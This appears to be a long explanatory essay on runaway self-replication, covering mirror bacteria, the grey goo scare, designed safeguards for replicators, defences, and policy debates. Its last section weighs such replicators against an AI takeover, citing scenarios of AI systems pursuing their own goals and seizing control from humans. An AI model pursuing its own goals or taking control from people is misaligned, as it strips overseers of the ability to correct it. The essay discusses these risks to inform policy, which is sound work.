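Their argument about infection is that the immune system might fail to clear mirror bacteria from the body. Bacteria leak in all the time through small wounds and the linings of the gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them away. But many of the sensors that first detect bacteria fit molecules of only one handedness, as a glove fits one hand. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps start the production of antibodies, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. If the body failed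 to respond, mirror bacteria could multiply unchecked. They might also infect a very wide range of hosts, because they might not need the special adaptations that ordinary pathogens use to infect a particular species.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps of an immune response, since a body that doesn't detect an invader may never start making antibodies.

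Outdoors, the advantage would come from having few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, because much of the food would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues concluded that there are enough of these for common bacteria to grow in many natural places, including inside a host.

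Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, disagrees. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he predicted that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Under the growth rule, the outcome depends on whether they would lose more from copying slowly than they would gain from avoiding viruses and predators. Suppose that an ordinary bacterium in a pond only just replaces itself, and that viruses and predators cause 60 per cent of its deaths. A mirror version that avoided all of those deaths would die at 40 per cent of the normal rate. If poor food halved its copying rate, its reproduction number would be 1.25 and it would spread, but if the copying rate fell to a third, the number would be 0.83 and it would die out. Nobody has measured the real figures for a mirror bacterium, and they would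 differ from pond to pond.

Critics have also questioned the argument about immunity. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, points out that bacteria contain complex sugars called glycans, which vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA do. The immune system might therefore react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to mirror proteins alone. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that takes the danger seriously, told Ireland that immune detection was the next major question to test, and that scientists could test it without making anything that brings mirror life closer. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

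The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that nobody could confirm some of the predictions, such as whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, without creating them. Creating them to find out would be very dangerous, so some of the uncertainty will remain.

### How far away is mirror life?

Adamala and colleagues thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. Other estimates from the same group run from 10 to 30 years. Zhu considers it far beyond present science. Zhu's laboratory needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It had also been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A bacterium contains hundreds or thousands of different components, some of which nobody has fully described.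 Zhu also wrote that researchers did not yet know how to assemble even a normal self-replicating cell from its parts.

Researchers have since come closer to making a mirror cell. Earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times, a University of Minnesota team reported that it had made a synthetic cell, SpudCell, from non-living components, and that the cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell was not a mirror cell or, according to the article, alive in the usual sense. The article also cites a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that very powerful AI could shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

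A mirror bacterium is still closer to being feasible than Freitas's diamond machines. Building the mirror image of a working cell would be extremely hard, but its makers would not have to invent a way for a molecular machine to feed, copy its plan and survive in soil, because ordinary bacteria already do all of this.

### What scientists and governments have asked for

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. They argued that scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but that evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and somebody else could later make a version without it. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deliver them across whole ecosystems to protect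 every wild plant and animal.

Many institutions have since taken similar positions. At a 2025 biotechnology conference in the tradition of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, signatories of a statement said that people should not create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Several American funders ruled out paying for such work. According to Ireland, Britain's main research funder did less, only adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

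In February 2026, the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. It compared developing treatments to responding to a new pandemic, when companies would have to make drugs and vaccines quickly and distribute them fairly around the world. Protecting every affected species, it said, would probably be impossible. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules as low. It called for a global forum to agree on red lines. The Straits Times reports that in July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that cannot receive federal funding.

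Few people now argue for making a mirror bacterium, but researchers disagree about how early to stop. Katarzyna Adamala, who co-wrote the Science warning, would stop before anyone makes mirror ribosomes, because the remaining steps to a mirror bacterium would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build the ribosomes because they could produce long-lasting drugs much faster than chemists can. Ellington compared acting this early to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime.

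Zhu proposes waiting to write rules until a checkpoint, when someone first assembles a normal self-replicating cell from biological parts, and argues that there would still be time then. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) objects to this kind of plan because there are few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. SpudCell shows that it can also be hard to tell when a checkpoint has been reached, since people could argue for years over whether a cell that divides a few times counts.

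Kalra and colleagues have the stronger case on banning the mirror organism itself. Scientists can make useful mirror molecules without it, so they would lose little from a ban, while a mistake might be irreversible. The case for banning mirror ribosomes is weaker, because a ban would do real harm to medicine and a ribosome can't replicate by itself. As of autumn 2026 there was no binding worldwide ban on either, and restrictions on public funding did not apply to privately funded laboratories.

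## What has been done to prevent runaway replication, and what could stop it?

Governments began to restrict mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. Self-replicating machines drew a burst of public attention two decades earlier, but that attention led mostly to work on a different danger.

### The grey goo scare

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species. Many experts thought the warning belonged in science fiction, as a document for a 2003 U.S. House of Representatives hearing noted, but the article started a public argument. In 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* brought the idea to a much larger audience. In the novel, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and, according to University of Toronto Magazine, infect people and make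 them melt.

*The Big Down* (2003), a report from the Canadian campaign group ETC Group, asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles and were already on sale. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group also wanted to shut down all research on molecular manufacturing, which hardly anyone was doing. The group's director, Pat Mooney, was less worried about mechanical replicators than about "green goo" made from living material. He pointed out in Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* that yeast and fungi can already replicate themselves. Later concern about mirror bacteria suggests that his judgement was sound.

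In 2003, Prince Charles, now King Charles III, asked to meet scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to discuss nanotechnology's "enormous environmental and social risks", according to Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003). Newspapers reported that he feared grey goo, and the chairman of a parliamentary science committee told him to "keep his nose out".

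A year later, the Prince of Wales replied in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* that he had never used the phrase and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He worried that only about 5 per cent of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went on environmental, social and ethical questions. He also asked who would pay if something went wrong, and whether the technology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

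The Independent credits the row with prompting the government and the Royal Society to investigate. The Royal Society wrote the resulting report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), with the Royal Academy of Engineering. It called for urgent research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit people's exposure. An annex on grey goo found no evidence that anyone would develop nanoscale mechanical replicators in the foreseeable future.

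An act that the U.S. Congress passed in November 2003 ordered the National Research Council to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. It listed self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature, and defences among the subjects. Some of the wording came from the Foresight Institute, whose president had testified to Congress. The act also ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, and Freitas and Merkle were mistaken when they complained in their survey that the final version kept only that study. The final version did drop an earlier question about who should have access to molecular manufacturing.

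The National Research Council's 2006 review found Drexler's proposals too untested to judge. Its chapter on responsible development reports that the government planned to spend $38.5 million in 2006 on research into health and environmental risks, which officials defined as the risks from nanoscale materials and products. The National Science Foundation also gave $1.3 million to a University of South Carolina programme whose subjects included the risks of self-replication.

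So the scare helped prompt useful research on particles that people might breathe in, but that research had little to do with machines that copy themselves.

When Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*, he feared that readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the dangers, but many remembered only the swarms of self-replicating machines. Researchers in other fields that had adopted the word "nanotechnology" wanted nothing to do with grey goo, and some denied that molecular manufacturing was possible at all. In 2004 Drexler wrote that he should have picked a less catchy term than "grey goo", and that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice. He also wished he had started with the desktop factory, which he described as having a fan, small rubber feet and no more mobility than a printer.

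Drexler thought the scare had distracted people from the more pressing question of what governments and companies would deliberately do with cheap, precise manufacturing, especially in an arms race. But the abstract of his paper with Phoenix, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), also says that people "can and should" prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator.

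### Designing a replicator that can't run away

A designer can leave out something that a runaway machine would need, such as stored instructions for copying itself. In the broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends each machine its building instructions one step at a time, and the machine erases each step after carrying it out. If the transmitter stops sending, copying stops, even if there are a billion machines and nobody knows where they are. The machines also have very little inherited information that could mutate.

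This works only if the transmitter sends the copying instructions themselves. The Conficker worm kept spreading after defenders had largely cut it off from its makers, because every copy already contained the code for spreading. An engineer might recreate this problem by giving the machines some memory so they could keep working when the signal dropped out. Somebody could also record the signal and replay it from another transmitter. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) describes a version that encrypts the instructions, which would make this harder. But a person who stole the key could command every machine in range.

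Another approach is to make the machines depend on an artificial "vitamin", a fuel or part that doesn't exist in nature. NASA's lunar factory would have relied on imported chips because it couldn't make them, but here the designer creates the dependence on purpose. Suppose the vitamin makes up 1 per cent of each machine's weight. If a lorry spills a kilogram of it, machines nearby can build at most 100 kilograms of copies. That limit is firm, but it still allows about 100 million billion machines the size of bacteria. If they can also salvage the vitamin from broken machines, a population of that size could last indefinitely. The vitamin will also gradually stop being rare if many factories use it.

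In 2015, researchers tested the idea on living replicators by altering *E. coli* to need an artificial amino acid. In the best strains, they found no cells that could grow without it among about 100 billion tested. But that many bacteria weigh only about a tenth of a gram. An industrial tank can hold a million times as many, so an escape too rare to show up in the test could still happen there.

Limiting how many copies each machine can make doesn't necessarily stop the population from growing. If each machine may make only two copies, the reproduction number is two and the population can grow for as long as its supplies last. The machines need a counter that falls by one with every generation and stops the copying at zero. If each machine makes two copies, a counter that starts at ten limits one machine to 2,046 descendants, while one that starts at 40 allows over two trillion.

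Human cells have a counter of this kind. The caps on the ends of their chromosomes shorten as the cells divide, and most ordinary cells stop dividing after several dozen divisions. Most cancers avoid this limit by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. A replicator's counter could fail in the same way, and the machines whose counters failed would keep multiplying after the others had stopped.

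A termination date has the same weakness. Suppose a trillion machines are all due to stop on the same date, but the clock has failed in one in a billion of them. A thousand machines will keep replicating. If their offspring inherit the fault, the population can return to a trillion after 30 doublings, and none of those machines will stop. Drexler's assemblers would take a little over eight hours to double 30 times.

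Designers can make such faults rarer by encrypting the plan so that one wrong bit scrambles all of it, as the forum commenter suggested. This requires an encryption method that mixes the whole plan together. With some common methods, changing one bit of the stored plan changes only one bit of the decoded plan, so the mutation survives. Even with a suitable method, errors can still occur after the machine has decoded the plan.

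Encryption can also stop people from stealing or altering a design. Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting of the proposed safeguards because viruses hijack cells in much the same way. He wondered whether cells had evolved encryption of their own. But a machine that reads an encrypted plan must hold the key or receive it, and anyone who can take the machine apart may be able to find the key.

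Combining safeguards greatly reduces the risk of accidents. If three safeguards each fail independently in one copy in a million, all three fail at once in only one copy in a billion billion. But failures can also accumulate over generations. A machine with a broken clock still works in a factory that supplies its vitamin, and it passes the broken clock on to its copies. One of its descendants may later lose the need for the vitamin. To get the full benefit of three safeguards, the owner has to test all of them in every generation and scrap any machine that fails one. Even then, the safeguards don't protect against a person who deliberately removes all three.

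### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute combined most of these ideas in a set of guidelines that began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The central rule of the June 2000 version, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. That version also discourages evolution and recommends keeping records that would let people trace every replicator. Companies that complied might get cheaper insurance. Joy took part in the discussions and suggested making insurance compulsory for developers.

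Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle worked, was the first company to support the guidelines. Dyson thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with their rules on genetic engineering.

By the sixth draft, in 2006, Jacobstein had turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from zero to five. The scorecards might help a careful company, but they don't prevent a careless one from giving itself a five. Jacobstein acknowledged that industry had found the guidelines hard to accept because of their open discussion of long-term risks and regulation. He hoped they would eventually become specific enough to enforce, perhaps through laboratory certificates, surprise inspections and heavy penalties.

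The model was the US National Institutes of Health's 1970s rules for genetic engineering. Privately funded laboratories submitted their experiments for review even though they didn't have to, which suggests that voluntary rules can work. But biologists were already doing those experiments, so the rules asked them to change their behaviour. In 2006 nobody could build a free-range machine, so promising not to build one required no change in behaviour. The promise is therefore little evidence of what companies would do if such machines became possible and profitable.

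### Which rules apply in 2026?

The Foresight guidelines are not binding. The clause that Congress passed in 2003 was still in the U.S. Code in 2019, but it only orders a study and places no limits on anyone who builds a replicator.

Binding rules are clearest for software. Releasing a worm is a crime in many countries, and an American court convicted Morris under a computer crime law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One example in its preamble is models copying themselves.

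General laws on pollution, product safety and negligence apply to physical replicators. A company whose machines damaged a forest would probably be sued, and that risk might make companies more careful. But lawsuits mostly come after the damage, and if the machines ruined a whole continent, no company could pay for it.

The law on weapons is less certain. The main treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover living agents, toxins and poisonous chemicals, and Jacobstein warned that molecular machines built as weapons might fall outside existing agreements. He thought it could be wrong to add all molecular manufacturing to these treaties, because it would be a general way of making things, like chemistry. Particular weapons made with it might belong there.

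Freitas had proposed a more direct rule in 2000, an immediate international moratorium on experiments with "artificial life" in non-biological hardware, meaning machines that forage for themselves and replicate. He exempted living organisms, which already had their own rules, and computer simulations, which he wanted to continue as preparation. The rule would cover the dangerous machines but not the nanofactory or the DNA robots, which cannot forage.

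### Watching and defending

Because some people might ignore a moratorium, Freitas also wanted surveillance and defences. Satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same part of the Earth, would monitor it continuously for unexplained hot spots. Over the longer term, researchers would simulate attacks, sample land, sea and air for replicators, and work out how defensive machines could distinguish hostile machines from friendly ones.

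Freitas preferred defenders that could not replicate, so they could not start an outbreak of their own. A factory would make them in advance and store them around the world. He thought they would have a natural advantage because they could concentrate on attacking, while the replicators also had to feed, build copies and protect themselves. Breaking a complicated machine is also usually easier than building one, just as a small missile can sink a ship. But if an attacker's machines multiplied quietly and then switched from copying to destruction, only the advantage of having prepared beforehand would remain fully effective.

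His condition for holding a population steady is:

G ≥ (t/τ) · B

B is the total mass of the replicators, G is the total mass of the defenders, τ is the replication time, and t is the time one defender needs to find and disable one replicator. If replicators and defenders weigh the same, this is the growth rule again, and the defenders must destroy replicators at least as fast as the replicators copy themselves. If copying takes 1,000 seconds and finding and disabling a replicator takes 100, a tonne of defenders can keep ten tonnes of replicators from increasing.

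A bigger stockpile of defenders adds little time. With the same figures, 100 tonnes of defenders can hold 1,000 tonnes of replicators, and 1,000 tonnes can hold 10,000. But replicators that double every 1,000 seconds grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes in 55 minutes, so ten times as many defenders would add only 55 minutes.

Freitas expected t to be much shorter than τ. That is plausible when replicators are plentiful, but t includes search time, which grows as replicators become scarce. If defenders search at random, halving the number of replicators doubles the time needed to find each one, so the number of defenders required doesn't fall as the outbreak shrinks. Together, the defenders have to search the whole infested area about once every replication time until no replicators are left.

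Freitas's plan for removing airborne "grey dust" shows how demanding this is. People would launch 88 kilograms of defenders at each of a million sites, roughly one per town, to form a net over the entire planet with holes less than half a micrometre wide. The net would sink at ten centimetres a second and take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere. But the dust copies itself in 46 minutes. During exponential growth, any machines the net missed could multiply by a factor of tens of trillions before the next sweep.

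Freitas also mentioned a version that would filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The dust would then grow by less than 40 per cent between sweeps, and catching 30 per cent of it each time would be enough. But this version needs 10,000 times as much net, about 44 million tonnes, which somebody would have to make beforehand.

Neither net would reach machines inside animals. Freitas estimated that when the dust had blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight, each bird would have about 40 machines trapped in its lungs and air sacs, and each person would have about 10,000. He suggested inspecting or quarantining birds and insects as they passed through the net.

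### Guards in every cell

Freitas also calculated what it would take to protect plants and animals from the inside. He estimated that they contain about 3 × 10²⁶ cells, not counting bacteria. If each microscopic monitor spent 100 seconds per cell, about 10²¹ monitors could examine every cell once a year. Packed together, they would fill less than half an Olympic swimming pool, and they would use about as much power as ten large power stations produce.

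One visit a year could be enough to catch machines that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, because the monitors only have to find one to raise the alarm. The more replicators there are, the sooner that happens. If a single machine got into a tree and its descendants doubled every 1,000 seconds, a monitor would probably come across one of them after about four hours, when there would be about 20,000, weighing less than a millionth of a gram in total. This is far better than satellites could do, provided that the monitors recognise what they find.

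They could also mistake healthy cells for intruders. Together they would examine about 10¹⁹ cells a second. If they misidentified one healthy cell in a million billion, they would raise about 10,000 false alarms every second. A fault in their shared program could harm nearly every plant and animal at once.

This is why Joy called a shield against ecophagy "outlandishly dangerous" and couldn't imagine that anyone would try to use it. Jacobstein conceded that skilled attackers might turn a defence against whatever it protected, much as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. But people are still better off with an immune system than without one, and he thought several layers of security could reduce the danger.

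Joy's objection is strong against a permanent shield inside every living thing, but weaker against defenders that stay in warehouses until an outbreak begins and can't copy themselves once released. Those defenders may run out, however. Jacobstein's draft allows for defensive machines that replicate under outside control, which would solve the supply problem but bring back some of the original danger.

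### Should people give up the research?

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge because he considered the technologies that would follow too dangerous to have.

Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would make the world more dangerous. They expected somebody to carry on in secret, while the ban mostly stopped the responsible researchers who would otherwise have developed defences. Jacobstein added that even a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the remaining 0.01 per cent free to build the machines. Governments can guard the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons, but molecular machines could be made from carbon, which is everywhere.

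Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, supports the argument by quoting the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Reynolds wrote that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that as a result German missiles bombarded London instead of the other way round. The example supports the claim that rivals may go ahead. It gives much weaker support to the claim that research brings protection, because nobody could shoot down a V-2 rocket in flight, and British rockets of the same kind would not have changed that.

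The two sides differ mainly over whether research would help defenders more than attackers. Freitas and Merkle relied on Freitas's finding that effective defences should be feasible, but his critics had already questioned how much warning there would be. If a good defence is impossible, or too dangerous to use, research by responsible people mainly helps somebody else build the weapon sooner.

Computer viruses suggest that this could happen through carelessness as well as malice. Freitas and Merkle describe an Austrian programmer who put a free virus-making program online in 2003. A journalist who tried it only had to name the virus and choose what it should destroy, though the program warned that spreading the virus was illegal. A similar program for free-range machines would make a ban almost useless, which supports Freitas and Merkle's doubts about bans. But skilled people would have to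 do the research before such a program could exist, which supports Joy's case for limiting research.

Freitas and Merkle also compared future defences against molecular machines to firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft for forest fires, and expected them to be just as effective. The comparison is less reassuring than they intended, because large forest fires often burn until the weather changes.

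In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Freitas and Merkle wanted to ban the most dangerous machines by law and regulate safer ones more lightly, just as governments ban some drugs and let shops sell others. By late 2003 Joy was saying that these technologies would not stop on their own and that people should "give the good guys a head start". The remaining disagreement is about research on molecular manufacturing in general.

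A narrow ban on free-range machines is easier to defend than a ban on the whole field, because manufacturers don't need such machines and would lose little. Scientists have made a similar argument for banning mirror bacteria. Banning the whole field would mean giving up possible medicines and cleaner industry. Such a ban would also be hard to define, and might have to cover the experiments that place two carbon atoms at a time.

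However, a narrow ban would be hard to enforce once nanofactories that could make the forbidden parts were common. The Foresight guidelines would let people buy most products freely but restrict the technology for developing new ones to those who agreed to the rules. Someone would still have to decide who counted as responsible, and Jacobstein admitted that countries would struggle to agree on that.

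## Is this danger nearer than an AI takeover?

Joy wanted to limit research because he thought a few skilled people might soon be able to cause a catastrophe without a government's resources. Other writers have ranked mindless replicators, especially engineered germs, ahead of an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals take control from humans. Such a ranking can mean that one danger will arrive sooner or that it is more likely to happen at all. These claims differ because a danger that could arrive next year may still be very unlikely.

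### What Joy feared

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single microbe or robot can become many. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying was already familiar. He thought it could at worst disable a machine or a network there, but could do far more damage in the physical world.

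Joy also expected these technologies to be much easier to obtain than the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually took large programmes. With the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." People can copy that knowledge for free. Companies were doing most of the research, so inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous work from ordinary business.

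Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A laboratory might cause it by accident, or an individual might cause it on purpose. The attacker wouldn't have to be suicidal, because a molecular weapon might be designed to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group. Joy also warned that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication could come as suddenly as mammal cloning did.

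The argument is strongest for genetics. A biologist who alters a germ starts with something that already feeds and copies itself, so knowledge and an ordinary laboratory may be enough. For nanotechnology, somebody would first have to invent the necessary tools, since the best existing tools still place two carbon atoms at a time in an extreme vacuum. Knowledge alone would be dangerous only after nanofactories had become common.

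Joy's essay only partly supports the claim that mindless replicators are the nearer danger, because he was just as worried about intelligent robots. His concern began in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious, but the dangers Joy went on to describe don't depend on whether they can be.

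Bill Joy took one scenario of a machine takeover from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist called the Unabomber, whose manifesto Ray Kurzweil had quoted. Kaczynski wrote that people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy took another from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to what happened when mammals crossed from North America and wiped out most of South America's marsupials.

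Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely by 2020 and that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He expected robots that made improved copies of themselves to follow soon afterwards. His dates put molecular machines about ten years ahead of intelligent ones, but 2020 passed without an assembler.

### Writers who put replicators first

The British astronomer Martin Rees comes closer to a full ranking of these dangers. His 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, covered many threats, and The Spectator (2003) highlighted its scenario of tiny machines turning the Earth into grey goo. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that his 50 per cent estimate was for a setback to civilisation within the century as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die, though people sometimes misread the estimate as the chance of human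 extinction.

Rees worried most about germs. According to The Independent, he bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. COVID-19 killed more than a million people that year, but nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic doesn't clearly support his forecast.

Rees (2017) argued in *Curtains For Us All?* that governments and most terrorist groups have little use for a germ that might kill anyone, including their own side. But a fanatic who believed there were too many people on Earth wouldn't care who died, and could work with equipment found in many university and company laboratories. Rees called this "number one on my list" of realistic scares. He favoured regulation but doubted anyone could enforce it worldwide, any more than governments can enforce drug laws.

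He still held this view in June 2026, when he told Physics Today that his worst nightmare was an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of electricity and internet networks (*Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*). The notes to an interview on the podcast Keen On America describe him as "very skeptical" about an AI takeover.

Rees's main example is an organism that somebody releases on purpose. It supports the claim that a mindless replicator could kill millions of people before any AI took control, but it provides little evidence about robots or molecular machines.

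In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed sudden ways in which humanity might die out, roughly from most to least probable. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, giving the example of self-replicating robots the size of bacteria. Badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, came fourth. Accidental grey goo, in which self-replicating machines escape by mistake, came sixth. Bostrom offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion, and later became much better known for his warnings about AI.

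### Is copying the lower bar?

The general argument that runaway replicators are the nearer danger is that copying is easier than outwitting humanity. To take control, an AI would have to out-plan the governments, armies and companies trying to stop it, while a runaway population only has to copy itself faster than people remove it. Bacteria can do that without a brain, and the Slammer worm did it with a very short program. The history of life seems to support this argument, since microbes were multiplying billions of years before any animal could make a plan.

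However, this comparison leaves out the physical work. A machine that builds its own body from raw materials has to do its own chemistry and manufacturing, while an AI, like a computer worm, can run on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain. Engineers may therefore find physical self-copying harder to achieve, even though it takes less intelligence.

The history of life is also a poor guide to which danger will come first. Natural selection can't begin until something makes copies, so replication had to come before intelligence. Engineers can work in either order. They built a computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they still haven't built a machine that can make a copy of itself out of soil.

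Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had once spent months depressed about grey goo, made a similar point in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), his reply to Joy. He recalled that early nanotechnology enthusiasts soon found such machines harder to design than they had expected. He also wrote that nobody had yet built the self-replicating machine that von Neumann described half a century earlier. In the quarter-century since, researchers have built DNA robots that join ready-made plates, but no machine that can feed itself.

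The argument works much better for software, where copying is easy. The Morris worm got out of control in 1988, decades before any AI could plan an attack. But it was a nuisance for a few days, while a takeover could be permanent. A fair comparison is between a replicator and a takeover that would do similar harm. To be that destructive, a replicator would have to survive in many different places and withstand or outrun an organised effort to remove it, which is much harder than copying alone. The forum post's claim that grey goo requires AI is an extreme version of this objection. Mirror bacteria are probably the best counterexample, if the warnings about them are correct.

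### How society might get in the way

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, thought Joy had left people out of his forecast. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they called this "tunnel vision", in which a forecaster extends a technology's progress into the future and ignores everyone who might change its course.

They gave examples from nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light ordinary homes and power family rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Technical problems, costs, protests and regulation had got in the way.

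Genetically modified crops had recently met similar resistance. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops. Companies that had expected to sell modified crops easily were struggling to win back customers.

The economist Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake about human replication. He assumed that the population would keep doubling every 25 years, making it 256 times larger after two centuries. Food production would grow only nine-fold in that time. By 2000 the population had grown about six-fold, and food production had kept up. Brown and Duguid added that exaggerated fears can also do harm, as when Malthus's forecast helped justify harsh treatment of the poor.

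Brown and Duguid's main argument about mindless replicators was that copying always depends on surroundings, which people can change. People have slowed diseases by washing their hands and building sewers, and they can disconnect a computer from a network. Brown and Duguid expected the first artificial replicators to be weak and to need specialised conditions, which would give their makers a way to control them. This fits the DNA robots and NASA's lunar factory, which would both stop without supplies.

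Brown and Duguid's argument fits living replicators less well, as one of their own examples shows. An Australasian seaweed escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and spread across the sea floor off France and California, where conditions suited it and it had no predators. Social pressure also takes time. A boycott can change a company's plans over several years, but it won't stop Rees's fanatic or a population of machines that doubles every hour.

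Brown and Duguid were even less worried about intelligent robots. They cited a 2000 conference on humanoid robots where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people. On a scale from zero to five, the collective rating was zero. Brown and Duguid thought that artificial life would remain mostly a metaphor for society until machines could do things like hold a debate, survive a committee meeting or reach an agreement. They thought Joy had exaggerated both dangers, so their reply doesn't support treating AI as the nearer danger.

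### Weapons that don't copy themselves

Chris Phoenix, who co-wrote the 2004 safe manufacturing paper with Drexler, thought molecular manufacturing would bring worse dangers than grey goo, and sooner. In Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* (2004), he wrote that a free-range machine would be very hard to build. A weapon from a nanofactory wouldn't need to feed or copy itself. It could also destroy things faster than grey goo, and its owners would find it easier to justify using because they could control it.

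*Small Machines, Big Choices*, which Treder and Phoenix wrote for a 2008 conference in Oxford, puts an arms race that leads to global war at the top of its list of dangers. Mark Gubrud had explained, in a paper on the Foresight Institute's website, how such an arms race might start. If two roughly equal countries had military factories run by advanced AI, neither could safely let the other start building first. If both arsenals kept doubling, the country that started late would stay outnumbered. Once the two forces were close together at sea or in space, whichever side struck first would have an advantage.

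The factories in this scenario might copy themselves, although the weapons don't. Nanofactories that build more nanofactories would let a country keep doubling its arsenal, so self-replication could contribute to a catastrophe without any machine escaping human control.

Phoenix didn't think even this was close. According to notes published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014), he said existing nanotechnology might cause industrial accidents but probably not a catastrophe, and that the more serious risks were longer-term.

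### What the estimates say

The participants at the Oxford conference in July 2008 also gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, four of which bear on this question:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
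| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The ranking of these dangers depends on how severe the disaster is. Participants thought molecular weapons and engineered pandemics were more likely than AI to kill a million people. They thought AI was as likely as molecular weapons to cause human extinction, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident.

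This was an informal survey of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't state how many replied, left out blank answers even though some might have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". None of the questions was specifically about runaway replicators. Those on nanotechnology covered weapons, which need not copy themselves, and accidents, which could involve poisonous particles. If an AI built molecular machines that killed people, participants could have counted the deaths under AI or under nanotechnology. Every question had the same deadline, so the answers don't show which disaster people expected first.

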